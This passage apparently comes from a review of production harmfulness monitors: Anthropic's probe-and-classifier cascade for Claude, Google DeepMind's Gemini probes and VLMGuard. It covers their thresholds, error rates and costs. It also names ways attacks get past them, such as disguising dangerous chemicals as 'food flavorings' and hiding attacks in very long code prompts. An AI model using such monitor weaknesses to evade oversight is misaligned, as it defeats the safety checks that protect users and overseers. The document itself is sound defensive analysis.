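1. While Claude processes a prompt and writes its answer, a linear probe computes a harmfulness score at each token from the activations of all layers. It smooths the scores so that a single unusual token doesn't cause an alarm.
2. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the prompt and answer together, because an attacker can tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which makes the answer look harmless by itself.
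3. The system combines the two logits as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and decides from the result. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the combined logit is −0.7, so the classifier can overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must judge unfinished ones. A harmful exchange may begin with innocent sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed logit. If an exchange had three scored positions with logits of −4, −4 and 3, the last would get 99.8% of the weight. The loss then barely penalizes the probe for rating the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

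The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
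| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's rates come from a shadow deployment that began on December 1, 2025. For a month, the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Refusing every query the probe escalated would have caused about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only those the complete system flagged.

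In the third system, the small first-stage classifier accounted for about 77% of the computation because it read everything. The larger one processed about 10% of the traffic and accounted for the rest, about 6.4 of the 27.8 points. Reducing its traffic to 5.5% lowers this to 3.5 points, which is the final system's total. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that Claude has already computed. Anthropic estimates the total at roughly 1% extra computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

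The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first version's refusal rate of 0.38%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries, and two intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate should be somewhat lower.

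The evidence that the final system is more robust is also weak. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and we would expect 1.7 at the third system's rate. It is safer to conclude that the probe cut the system's compute by a factor of about eight without an obvious loss of protection.

### Two thresholds for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not production traffic.

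Their cascade has two thresholds for the probe's score. It accepts prompts below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model instructed to classify them. A score above the upper threshold is therefore enough to flag a prompt, whereas every refusal in Anthropic's system also depends on the second classifier.

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by assigning a weight to each error rate. The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. Because these weights apply to rates, how much a single error counts also depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 200 were an attack, a single missed attack would count about 20 times as much as a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt.

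The probe used in most of the experiments costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks, but the probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash and using the probe for the rest gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. A cascade that costs about one fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

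Both companies train their probes on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text, so the probes are not out-of-distribution detectors in the strict sense. Anthropic's labels come from synthetic data or another classifier, while security experts labeled many of Google's short prompts.

VLMGuard could still serve as the first stage of a cascade. At its loosest reported setting, it catches 95% of attacks and flags about 11% of ordinary traffic. That is far too much traffic to refuse, but it is close to the share that Anthropic's earlier cascade escalated. The second stage could not catch the other 5% of attacks, because the first stage would not pass them on.

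### Learning from the system's own traffic

VLMGuard is meant to learn from users' prompts, so the operator must be allowed to keep them. Fang and colleagues say that operators should collect prompts with consent, keep logs for a limited time and restrict which analysts can read them. They tested the method only on public benchmarks, so they did not measure how these restrictions affect the detector. Attackers may be less willing than other users to consent, in which case the stored prompts would contain too few attacks. Keeping logs for a short time also deletes old prompts that audits and retraining need.

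Changing the assistant model creates the same conflict. In the co-served mode, a new assistant produces different representations, so engineers must run the stored prompts through it and retrain the classifier. If they have deleted the prompts, the old vectors are of little use. The pre-filter mode avoids this because the open VLM can stay the same when the assistant changes. Fang and colleagues did not test a detector across a model update.

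Detectors can perform worse when the mix or length of prompts changes. As described earlier, VLMGuard's AUROC fell as harmless prompts accumulated in its training mixture. Kramár and colleagues found a much larger failure when they hid attacks in very long prompts full of computer code. A linear probe that was trained on short prompts and averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of the long ones, because a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

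Their chosen probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Although it wasn't trained on long prompts, it missed only 3% of the long attacks. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

A detector can also remove examples that are needed to train later detectors. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 50 attacks, and VLMGuard blocks 74.5% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. If the system logs only the prompts it accepts, about 13 attacks remain, and the contamination ratio falls from 0.5% to 0.13%. The remaining attacks are also the ones that the old detector scored as least suspicious. A new detector trained on this log might miss attacks that the old one caught. Fang and colleagues did not simulate this cycle.

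Operators can reduce the problem by storing blocked prompts along with accepted ones, subject to the same privacy rules. For a hallucination detector, they also need to store the original answers, including any that the system withheld or rewrote. People should also review a random sample of unflagged cases, because reviewing only flagged ones can't reveal what the detector misses.

False alarms may affect some users more than others, but Fang and colleagues report no figures for the languages and groups they recommend monitoring. The rate can also vary by subject. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.
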